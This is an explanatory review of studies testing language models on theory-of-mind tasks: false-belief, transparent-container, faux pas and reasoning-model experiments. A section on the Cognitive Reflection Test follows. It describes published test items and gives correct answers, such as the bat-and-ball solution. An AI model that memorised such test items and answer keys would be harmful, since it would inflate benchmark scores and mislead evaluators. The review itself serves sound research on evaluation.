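The errors are probably not independent, because a model with a bad rule will make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a model understands the facts of every contents story but always answers that the character believes the label. It correctly completes all eight sentences about the facts, as well as the belief sentences in the false-belief story, the control with the correct label, and the reversed versions of both. That makes 12 correct answers out of 16, but it solves no tasks. This rule fails under the strict score, whereas the first study could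 not detect it. But a model that answers at random also scores zero, so researchers need the individual answers to find out why a model failed.

Kosinski compared GPT-4's score of 75% to the performance of six-year-olds, using average scores from an analysis of 178 studies of children. His first study used a different source for the children's scores and compared a score of 70% to the performance of seven-year-olds. Neither group of children took his 16-prompt test. The ages give a rough idea of the difficulty but do not show that GPT-4 reasons like a six-year-old.

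He also found a correlation of .98 between the models' scores on the two types of task, and took it as a sign that both depend on a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs. But the correlation covered only 11 models, most of which solved few tasks or none, and the newer and larger models did better on both types. General improvement in handling language would produce the same correlation.

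Two of the controls look like Ullman's two alterations about trusted information, which GPT-3.5 had failed. In one, a cousin phones Sam and tells her that the bag contains popcorn, and 99.6% of GPT-4's 1,000 completions were "popcorn". In the other, Mark phones John and tells him that the cat is now in the box, and John looked in the box in all of GPT-4's completions.

But they are probably easier. Kosinski put each phone call at the end of the story, so the correct answer was also the most recent information. Ullman put the friend's advice before Sam reads the label, and had found that a label at the end of the story had a strong effect. In the one control where Sam learns the truth first and then reads a misleading label, GPT-4 was less certain, with 88.5% for "popcorn" and 11.5% for "chocolate". This is only one story, but it suggests that GPT-4 still had some of the weakness that Ullman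 found in GPT-3.5.

None of the controls includes a transparent container, so the test does not show whether GPT-4 had overcome that failure. Kosinski cites *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, by Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), among the papers that found abilities resembling theory of mind in language models. But the models struggled with adversarial examples, which are items altered to defeat shortcuts, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on shallow heuristics. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

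Contamination is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's score. An assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models in the study had trained on data from before September 2021. Later models may have trained on the stories, because Kosinski has since put them online. There appear to be no published results on the full 16-prompt test for models from 2025 or 2026.

### GPT-3 and people on the same stories

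Kosinski took his human scores from earlier studies of children. Trott and colleagues instead gave adults and GPT-3 the same new stories. Their GPT-3 model was text-davinci-002, the January 2022 model that solved 70% of the tasks in Kosinski's first study and 5% in his second.

Trott and colleagues wrote 12 transfer stories with 16 versions each, making 192 passages. In half the passages, the main character sees the object move, and in the other half the character is away. They also varied which location is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence contains "thinks". Every passage mentions each location twice. With these controls, a model could not do well just by choosing the location mentioned more often or most recently.

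GPT-3 gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages, while people were correct 82.7% of the time. When GPT-3 could produce any word, as the people could, its accuracy was 73.4%.

Human accuracy depends heavily on who is included. Of the 1,156 people who took part online, 513 failed at least one of two questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. Trott and colleagues excluded them, as planned before data collection. With everyone included, accuracy was 55.8%. Leaving out only the answers that named neither location raised it to 73.1%, just below GPT-3's score. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the two checking questions also named neither location, which suggests that many of these people had not read the passage properly. The figure after the planned exclusions is therefore probably the better estimate for attentive adults. But those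 exclusions selected people who had understood the story, and they raised human accuracy by much more than its lead of eight percentage points over GPT-3.

Scores also depend on what researchers count. The same model got about three-quarters of Trott and colleagues' passages right but solved only one in 20 of Kosinski's stricter tasks. The stories differed, and so did the scoring. Trott and colleagues counted single answers, while Kosinski counted a task as solved only after 16 correct answers in a row.

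Their results support one of Kosinski's worries about wording. GPT-3 leaned towards the old location when the sentence contained "thinks", and towards the object's real location when the character went to get it. People often write that someone "thinks" something when the person is wrong, and GPT-3 could have learned this from text. The same tendency may appear in Ullman's results. In all eight alterations, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong word a higher probability in the direct sentence than in the indirect one. Part of what looks like belief attribution in the direct sentences could be a response to a single verb.

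Trott and colleagues were mainly interested in children. According to one theory, children learn to reason about beliefs partly from language, through verbs such as "know" and "believe". GPT-3 learned only from text, so its success shows how much of this ability can come from language statistics alone. The test favors the theory, because GPT-3 had trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

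The researchers found that GPT-3's probabilities only partly accounted for people's answers. Whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict those answers after they controlled for GPT-3's preference between the two locations. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) quantified this in a new analysis of the same data in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. Features such as which location came first explained about 3% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. Adding GPT-3's probabilities raised this to about 33%, and adding whether the character had seen the move raised it to about 66%. So people were using the character's knowledge in a way that GPT-3's predictions did not capture. A better model might capture more of it, though Trott and colleagues report similar results from recent work with other models and a wider range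 of tasks.

### The 2025 letter to PNAS

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) responded to Kosinski's PNAS article with a letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, in which they compared the dispute to older ones about animals. Researchers who study animals often follow Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one is enough. Pang and colleagues concede that the rule may lack justification, but they still recommend ruling out simpler explanations first, and they suggest two for language models.

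One possible explanation for the higher scores is that developers trained the newer models on false-belief tasks. Pang and colleagues infer this from the sudden improvement, which is weak evidence because the newer models had improved at many other things too. The other possible explanation is pattern recognition. People who have a theory of mind wrote the training texts and rated the models' answers, so a model could learn the patterns that their reasoning leaves in language without reasoning about beliefs itself. Changing the names and objects in a story would not prevent this, so Pang and colleagues ask for tasks whose whole structure differs from the published ones. Kosinski's controls partly meet this request by changing the correct answer, but they keep the same plots.

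Pang and colleagues want conclusions to rest on many kinds of evidence, as in research on animals. Trott and colleagues had made a similar proposal, based on the philosopher Marta Halina's argument about how to tell whether an animal understands seeing. An animal that responds to closed eyes may have learned only that cue. If it responds in the same way to a turned head and a barrier, it is more likely to understand that in each case the other animal cannot see. Ullman's alterations can test for an understanding of belief in a similar way. Looking through a clear bag, hearing from a friend and having packed the bag are very different events, but each should lead Sam to expect popcorn.

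The letter also proposes a test for explicit training. A model trained on false-belief tasks should attribute a false belief even when the container is transparent, because the rest of the story follows the familiar pattern. Ullman had already run this test on GPT-3.5, which failed it when asked directly what Sam believes. But a model that had only learned the pattern from ordinary text would fail in the same way, as would one that did not understand what "transparent" implies. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply to the letter.

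## The transparent container: which inference fails, and how people and newer models do

When GPT-3.5 answered that Sam would believe the label on a transparent bag, it could have missed any of the three inferences needed for the correct answer: that the contents are visible, that Sam will see them when she reads the label, and that she will recognise them as popcorn. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested these inferences by writing them into the story one at a time. If a model's score rises once the story states an inference, the model was probably failing to make it unaided.

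### Adding one inference at a time

They started with 14 contents stories that Shapira and colleagues had altered using Ullman's approach. In one, Anna finds a transparent container filled with ice cream but labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted with her find. The model then completes "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam". Shapira and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each chose correctly only 18.8% of the time.

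Pi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each story at a temperature of 1 to find out how often a model made the mistake, not just which answer it was most likely to give. Each percentage in the table therefore comes from 280 answers.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
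| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so 20% means GPT-4 strongly preferred the label. It got one of the 14 stories right every time and averaged about 14% on the other 13.

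Neither the word "see-through" nor the statement that anyone can see inside made a detectable difference. GPT-4 might still have understood transparency poorly, but the statement should have made up for that by spelling out the consequence.

Stating that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score, though it still chose the label more often than the contents. The gain was similar when she looked first and read the label afterwards, so the model was probably not just naming whatever the story had mentioned last. Adding that she recognises what is inside made the biggest difference, and GPT-4 then solved 11 of the 14 stories by a measure similar to Kosinski's. GPT-3.5 did hardly better than guessing, so it was probably missing something else as well.

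The sentence about recognition could have helped merely because it puts more words between the label and the question, or because it refers to Anna's mind. Pi and colleagues wrote a control for each possibility after seeing the first results. They ran the controls only on GPT-4, because OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using.

In the first control, Anna recognises what the container says. This sentence is about as long as the successful one, but GPT-4 scored only 27%, so the extra distance from the label can't explain the 90% score. In the second, she visualises what is inside. GPT-4 scored 56%, which suggests that mentioning a mental act accounts for some but not all of the improvement.

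The first control isn't quite neutral, because it draws attention back to the label. That may be why GPT-4 did worse on it than when Anna only looked at the container. The second is a better comparison because it differs from the successful version by one word, and changing that word changes the score by 34 percentage points. But "visualises" is ambiguous, because someone who has just read "jam" might well visualise jam.

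Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar stories, because the version it passed is no more similar to the standard false-belief story than the versions it failed. That is a fair argument against pure pattern matching, but passing this version doesn't show much reasoning about belief. The story states that Anna recognises the contents, so the model only has to identify them and connect them with her delight.

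### Is the missing step about minds?

Whether GPT-4's mistake counts against its theory of mind depends on whether the inference it missed is part of theory of mind. Ullman himself now partly supports Kosinski's objection about transparency. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) say they would hesitate to blame a lack of theory of mind when a model or a person cannot apply the concept of transparency to the social situation. Keller and Eisenmann make the related point that a model that has learned about the world only from text has never seen a transparent bag.

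GPT-4 improved when the story described what Anna did and what she then knew. The explanations above would fit better if it had improved when the story explained that anyone could see inside. Pi and colleagues say that inferring recognition from looking is "arguably" a crucial part of theory of mind.

The standard task gives a further reason to agree with them. As Ullman noted, it already relies on the character being unable to see into the container, and young children understand that people know what is in an open container but not a closed one. A model that gives the same answer for a clear bag may not be basing either answer on what Sam can see.

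But recognition also depends on the object. Almost anyone can recognise ice cream through a clear tub, whereas people cannot tell by looking whether a clear bottle holds water or vodka. Hu and colleagues quote another of Shapira and colleagues' stories, in which a hard drive labelled "video files" contains only audio files. The alteration in that story is different. The engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and a transparent case would not have helped her. A reader has to know which things people can identify by sight, which requires knowledge about objects as well as minds.

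Hu and colleagues point out that children traditionally watched dolls or puppets act out these scenes, and could choose what to attend to. A reader of a written story gets only what the writer chose to mention, and may assume that every detail is there for a reason. Sam reads the label, and the story never mentions her looking at the popcorn, so a reader could take this as a hint that the label is what matters. Removing that hint may explain part of the improvement when Anna looks at the container.

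On balance, the experiment suggests that GPT-4 has trouble working out what people learn by looking. Pi and colleagues tested only models, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the same stories.

### People on the altered stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on 757 people, who failed half of the alterations.

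The experiment began when a reviewer asked for less familiar variations of the false-belief task and supplied one, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024). Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but doesn't. She moves them to the front pocket only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that this version might also trip up developmental psychologists who had read too many such stories and were skimming. Strachan and colleagues agreed that such changes could mislead people for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, and they tested their own altered stories on people as well as models.

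They used the original transfer task and Ullman's four alterations of it, which made five versions of each of three stories: John's cat, Lucy's orange juice and Grace's biscuits. Each person read one story in one version, and about 150 people saw each version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each answered every item in 15 separate chats, which gave 45 answers per model for each version.

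People did poorly when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them. Like the models, they tended to answer that the character would look where he or she had left the object. They did better when someone had told the character about the move and when the question was about the person who had moved the object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the two versions that people failed, and also the one in which the character was told about the move. LLaMA2-70B did about as badly, but it consistently passed the question about the mover. Strachan and colleagues chart the scores but give no percentages for the drop. Hu and colleagues add that the models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories.

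Strachan and colleagues noticed that in the two versions people failed, the character can learn where the object is only after coming back into the room. In the other two, the character knows before returning. People may therefore have answered for the moment when John opens the door, before he could see the cat.

The wording encourages that reading. The question is where John will "look for" the cat, and people don't usually look for something they can already see. The story also states that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Someone who answers "in the chest" may still understand that John will see the cat a moment later. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar plot or had overlooked the physical facts. Their design also doesn't distinguish either explanation from a different reading of the question.

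These results weaken two of Ullman's eight alterations as evidence that models differ from people. The alteration that adds a message is now better evidence of a difference, because people handled it and the GPT models did not. In that story, Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her. GPT-4 had handled the phone call in Kosinski's control, but that call came at the end of the story. Here the message comes earlier, and the story ends with the statement that Lucy doesn't know what happened in the kitchen. People evidently took that statement less literally, or remembered the message better.

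The results do not apply to the story about Anna's ice cream. Pi and colleagues write that people also struggled with the transparent version of the contents task, but all of Strachan and colleagues' stories were transfer tasks. People might find the contents version much easier, because "She loves eating" doesn't presuppose a search and Anna has the container in front of her from the start.

### Reasoning models on newly written stories

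De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) that newer models pass most of Ullman's kinds of alteration but still fail the two that people found hard. They tested four reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off, which was not possible with the others.

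All five models answered the standard transfer task perfectly, including Claude without reasoning, so the task no longer separates them. Grok-3-mini made the only error on the second-order version, which asks what one character thinks another believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) shows a similar trend in a different setting, where models had to act to give characters particular beliefs. Older models were less successful with second-order beliefs, while newer ones did about equally well with first- and second-order beliefs.

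De Haan and colleagues wrote their own altered stories because Ullman's are public and may be in the training data. In one, Jake finds a see-through cardboard box that contains children's toys but is labeled "nike shoes". In another, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out.

An answer earned full marks only if the explanation was also correct. It earned half marks if the reasoning was nearly correct or the model changed its answer when asked for a reason. Each score in the table is the average for two questions about one story, on a scale from 0 to 1.

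| Alteration | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a false label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Driver who cannot read a road sign | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Friend's advice to ignore the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Character who wrote the label himself | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
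| Object moved between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Object on the containers, not in them | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Phone call about the move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | **0.71** | **0.68** | **0.64** | **0.64** | **0.50** |

Newer models clearly do better than GPT-3.5 on the see-through box and the phone call. Comparisons between models are less certain because each alteration has only one story and some of the questions are poor. One question is which way the driver who can't read will turn, but he has no good reason to choose either way. R1's mistake on the story about the friend's advice also has more to do with the question than with reasoning about belief. Models had to judge whether it was true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, "is delighted to find it". R1 inferred that Jake knew the box contained toys, but answered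 "true" because it took his delight as a fact stated in the story.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed the two remaining alterations because solving them requires picturing the scene. Two results count against this. Three of the four reasoning models got full marks for the see-through box, which also involves seeing through a container, although that story states that the contents are visible. People, who can picture a room, failed the same two alterations in Strachan and colleagues' experiment.

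The difference in timing fits both sets of results. Jake has the box in front of him when he reads the label, whereas Adu has only just come back into the room. De Haan and colleagues' version with the flower on a chest doesn't mention that Adu looks around, so the expected answer is debatable. A model that scores zero on it may be giving the answer most people would, but this is a guess because the study didn't test people on these stories.

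Familiarity with this type of story seems to have contributed to the error too. In its reasoning about the flower, Claude correctly listed every event, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, without checking whether Adu could see the flower.

Switching Claude's reasoning off lowered its average from 0.71 to 0.50. The clearest example is the story in which Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that the label would override his memory. When asked why, it reversed its answer, explaining that Jake had packed the box and knew the label was false, and received half marks. Claude evidently could draw the right conclusion but didn't do so reliably on the first attempt.

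De Haan and colleagues see this as a gain in robustness, not a new kind of reasoning. They build on work by Yue and colleagues, who studied how developers train reasoning models by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can check and reinforcing the sequences of steps that lead to correct answers. Yue and colleagues found that this training mainly helps a model reach solutions it could already have found with enough attempts. De Haan and colleagues think the older models likewise had much of the ability needed for false-belief stories, but an odd prompt could easily make them fail.

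Claude's reversal is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it. Claude with its reasoning switched off has still had the same training, so its answers don't show what the model could do before that training. A better test would compare R1 with the model DeepSeek built it from, giving each many attempts at every story. If the original model found each of R1's solutions at least once, the case for robustness would be much stronger. De Haan and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind but didn't run one.

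They also cite 2025 results from Kim and colleagues on FANToM, a test about conversations in which some characters miss part of what is said. A model gets credit only if it answers every question in a set correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.4%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. However, o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored no more than 1.9%, so reasoning did not guarantee consistency.

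The results on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories about moved objects that includes true-belief stories, are harder to reconcile with a general gain in robustness. o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving its average at about 64%. A growing tendency to assume that the character is mistaken would produce this result. De Haan and colleagues note that the full o1 model did not follow the trend. More reasoning raised its true-belief score from 37% to 49%, while its false-belief score stayed above 95%.

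## The faux pas test: a failure and a success that both misled

In each story of the faux pas test, someone says something hurtful because they don't know or have forgotten an important fact. The key question is whether the speaker knew it, and the correct answer is always no. A model that assumes every character is mistaken can therefore get a perfect score, even though it will fail stories in which the character's belief is true.

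In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa comes round. Lisa calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether anyone said something they should not have, what they said, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. It also includes a question about the details of the story. The reader has to work out that Jill will feel hurt and that Lisa didn't realise what she was criticising, because the story states neither. According to Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, people usually develop this kind of social reasoning in early adolescence, years after they can pass the standard false-belief task.

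Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test and LLaMA2-70B did better than people. Their follow-up experiments suggest that both scores were misleading.

### Five tests and three models

The faux pas test was part of a battery of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Of the study's 1,907 human participants, 250 took the battery, with about 50 people on each test. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B each took every test in 15 separate chats during 2023.

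People and models all scored close to perfect on the standard false-belief task. The table shows the estimated difference, in percentage points, between each model's score and people's scores on the other four tests. The article prints these figures as *Z* values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | What the respondent does | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Tells ironic remarks from sincere ones | 0 | −17 | −42 |
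| Hinting | Works out what an indirect remark is asking for | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Strange Stories | Explains why a character lies, bluffs or jokes | +13 | −6 | −13 |
| Faux pas | Says whether the speaker knew | −40 | −80 | +10 |

GPT-4 scored slightly but detectably higher than people on irony and hinting, although the typical difference rounds to zero because many people got the same score. GPT-3.5's scores on hinting and Strange Stories were too close to people's to tell apart. LLaMA2-70B scored lowest on the first three tests, but it answered every faux pas question correctly in 14 of its 15 chats.

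Contamination does not explain this pattern. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for each published test, and a model that had memorised the old items should do worse on the new ones. Only GPT-3.5 did, and only on the faux pas test, where it had also done badly on the old items.

### Asking which answer is more likely

The GPT models' wrong answers were nearly all noncommittal. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 answered that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of 349 answers stated that the speaker did know. Both GPT models identified the remark as hurtful, and sometimes explained why. The scoring rules counted noncommittal answers as wrong, and people almost never gave them.

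Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Failure of inference.** The model cannot work out what the speaker knew.
- **Buridan's ass.** The model produces the right answer as one possibility among several but cannot rank them. The name comes from the donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay.
- **Hyperconservatism.** The model ranks ignorance as the likeliest explanation but does not commit to it without explicit evidence.

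To separate them, they changed the last question to whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. The new wording should not help if GPT-4 could not make the inference, and GPT-4 should call the possibilities equally plausible if it could not rank them. Instead, it answered every item correctly without further prompting. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%.

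Strachan and colleagues concluded that the GPT models had made the right inference but had been too cautious to state it. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could identify the likelier explanation. It is less clear that GPT-4 had already done so when it answered the original question, because the new wording presents both possibilities for comparison.

A second way of scoring the original answers adds to this doubt. In the supplementary information, Strachan and colleagues gave credit to any answer that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a plausible option, even without endorsing it. The GPT models' scores barely rose, so most of their failed answers had not even presented the correct explanation as plausible. Strachan and colleagues write that GPT models may be able to make such inferences but not do so spontaneously, which is a different limitation from knowing the most likely answer and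 not giving it.

The models' reasons for their correct answers don't help much in deciding. The most common kind of reason was circular. For example, Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realising that Jill had just bought them. Few explanations went beyond the story. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg had warned that many seemingly correct answers make sense only because a human reader interprets them generously. They call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding.

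### Varying what the speaker probably knew

The new question still had the same correct answer every time. A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour pointed out that a model biased toward that answer could pass without understanding anything. In the published reviewer reports, the reviewer describes asking GPT-4 whether someone "in the story" had said something they should not have, without giving it a story. When limited to yes or no, GPT-4 answered yes in almost all of 15 attempts.

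Strachan and colleagues replied that a preference for "yes" could not explain answers to a question about whether someone "knew or didn't know". But they accepted that a preference for "didn't know" could, and they designed the belief likelihood test to check for it. They wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one story, Michael was an awkward, poetry-writing boy at school who has since become confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class, and only her remark to him changes:

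- In the faux pas version, she describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes that he won't come.
- In the neutral version, she asks Michael whether he knows where the bar is.
- In the knowledge-implied version, she asks whether he still writes poetry.

The question is always whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class. Someone who follows the story should answer "didn't know" more often in the first version than in the second, and "knew" more often in the third. Each of 900 new participants answered one item, and each model answered every item 15 times, or 90 times per version.

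People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered "didn't know" more often in the faux pas version than in the neutral one, and less often in the knowledge-implied version. LLaMA2-70B also answered "didn't know" more often in the faux pas version than in the neutral one, but showed no detectable difference between the neutral and knowledge-implied versions. The table shows how often people and GPT-4 gave unsure answers about what the speaker knew, and how often people and all three models answered that someone had said something they should not have.

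| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsure what the speaker knew | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4: unsure what the speaker knew | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| People: reported an inappropriate remark | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4: reported an inappropriate remark | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5: reported an inappropriate remark | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B: reported an inappropriate remark | 100% | 100% | 100% |

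GPT-4 hesitated more than people did even when asked only which possibility was more likely. Its answers also followed what each remark implied, so this hesitation is the best evidence for Strachan and colleagues' proposal that GPT-4 was being cautious. Hesitating was reasonable in the neutral version, because a question about the bar gives no clue whether Amanda recognises Michael. In the knowledge-implied version, GPT-4 was unsure in 17 of 90 answers, while people were unsure in none of 298.

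The last row gives the clearest evidence against LLaMA2-70B. The model reported an inappropriate remark every time, including when Amanda asked for directions to the bar. It had probably learned to associate the questions with an offence, whatever the story contained.

The evidence that it also attributed ignorance regardless of the story is weaker. Its answers changed between the faux pas and neutral versions, which would not happen if it always answered "didn't know". For the comparison in which its answers did not detectably change, the study reports a Bayes factor of 0.56. The data were therefore only about 1.8 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.8), which is close to no evidence either way. Strachan and colleagues appropriately say only that the model's perfect score "may be illusory".

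The original test therefore ranked the models in the wrong order, scoring LLaMA2-70B above GPT-4 even though GPT-4's answers depended much more on what had happened in each story. The difference appeared in a set of stories in which the correct answer changed.

Some versions of the test already guard partly against respondents who see an offence everywhere. Holl-Etten and colleagues used an adult version that mixes ten faux pas stories with ten control stories in which nobody says anything awkward. Such a respondent would fail the control stories. Strachan and colleagues' main test had only faux pas stories, so it could not detect this bias.

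### Is hesitation a mistake?

Calling GPT-4's answers a failure assumes that "no" is correct and "unclear" is wrong. Another reviewer at Nature Human Behaviour shared GPT-4's intuition about a story in which Uncle Tom is offered a pie and says he doesn't like apple. Tom may have known the pie was apple and assumed his hosts knew he disliked apple, when they had forgotten. The reviewer knew of a real case like this, involving banana cake.

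Strachan and colleagues checked their data and found that only 78.4% of people had given the expected answer to the pie story, the second-lowest figure for any item. They replaced it as the example in their article with the story about the curtains, for which 92.2% had given the expected answer. Most people do answer "didn't know" to the pie story, so GPT-4 differs from them. But the story doesn't rule out the other answer, and someone who points this out may have understood it well.

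People also lost marks for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. When Strachan and colleagues required correct answers to all four questions, human scores fell, mostly because of the question about whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have. A sizeable minority answered no because the speaker hadn't known the remark would offend. They had made the inference the test is meant to measure, but used it to excuse the speaker. GPT-4 still scored lower than people under this rule, but the estimated gap shrank from 40 points to 27.

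The cause of GPT-4's hesitation is also uncertain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up made them reluctant to go beyond the text. The reviewer who had raised the problem of bias objected that such a model should also fail the hinting test, which requires guessing at an unstated request. Strachan and colleagues replied that speculation is appropriate in the hinting test, whereas in the faux pas test the model must commit to an answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A more direct test would compare a model before and after it is trained as an assistant.

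The belief likelihood test is also small. Each model's 90 answers per version came from 15 repetitions of only six stories. The statistical tests count the repetitions as separate observations, which is the error Lin warns about.

Holl-Etten and colleagues provide some independent evidence that GPT-4's low score depended on how Strachan and colleagues asked the questions. In November 2023, they gave GPT-4 the adult version of the test and told it to choose the single most likely answer and to take the characters' perspective. It scored 92% in both English and German, close to the 95% an earlier study found in adults. Up to 42% of its answers still contained words such as "maybe", but the scorers recorded these separately instead of marking the answers wrong.

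The instruction may explain much of the improvement, but the stories, questions and scoring had changed too. The score covers six questions per story, and only one of them asks what the speaker knew or remembered. A model could get that question wrong every time and still score 83%. The score also leaves out the ten control stories, so a model that reported a faux pas in every story would lose no points for it.

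### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the belief likelihood test on models from 2025 or 2026. De Haan and colleagues gave their reasoning models the Strange Stories but not the faux pas test. GPT-5 answered and justified every question correctly, while Claude and R1 scored at least 0.83 out of 1 on each of the seven types of story. These results are weak evidence of how the models would do on the faux pas test, since GPT-4 failed it despite outscoring people on the Strange Stories.

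*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes 140 new faux pas stories with multiple-choice questions, on which people scored 80.4%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used this benchmark to compare reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with models that answer directly. But many of the faux pas questions have only "yes" and "no" as options, so a model cannot reply that the story leaves the matter unclear, the response for which GPT-4 lost most of its marks. A high score on these questions would therefore not show that the hesitation had gone.

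*UniToMBench* (2025) reports a result similar to LLaMA2-70B's success. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 64.8% of the faux pas questions correctly, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 73.8% correctly. When the prompt first made the models take a character's perspective, GPT-4o rose to 70.7% and GPT-4o-mini fell to 65%. The smaller model may have understood the stories better at first, or it may have had a bias that happened to match the answers. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with stories like the three about Amanda and Michael, but they would need to write new ones because the originals have been public since 2024.

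## The Cognitive Reflection Test: from intuitive errors to correct answers

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three short arithmetic problems, each with a tempting answer that is wrong. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced it to measure whether people resist giving the first response that comes to mind. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents. But if the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

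*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

The second problem asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes however many others are running. The tempting wrong answer is 100 minutes. In the third problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covers half the lake. The answer is day 47, the day before it covers the whole lake, and the tempting wrong answer is day 24.

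### What the score predicts in people

Frederick collected answers from 3,428 people, mostly American students. On average they solved 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none and 17% solved all three.

Frederick had several reasons to think that people who answered correctly had often thought of the wrong answer first. Some had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out next to 5 cents, but nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also estimated that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. And people did much better on a version without an obvious wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

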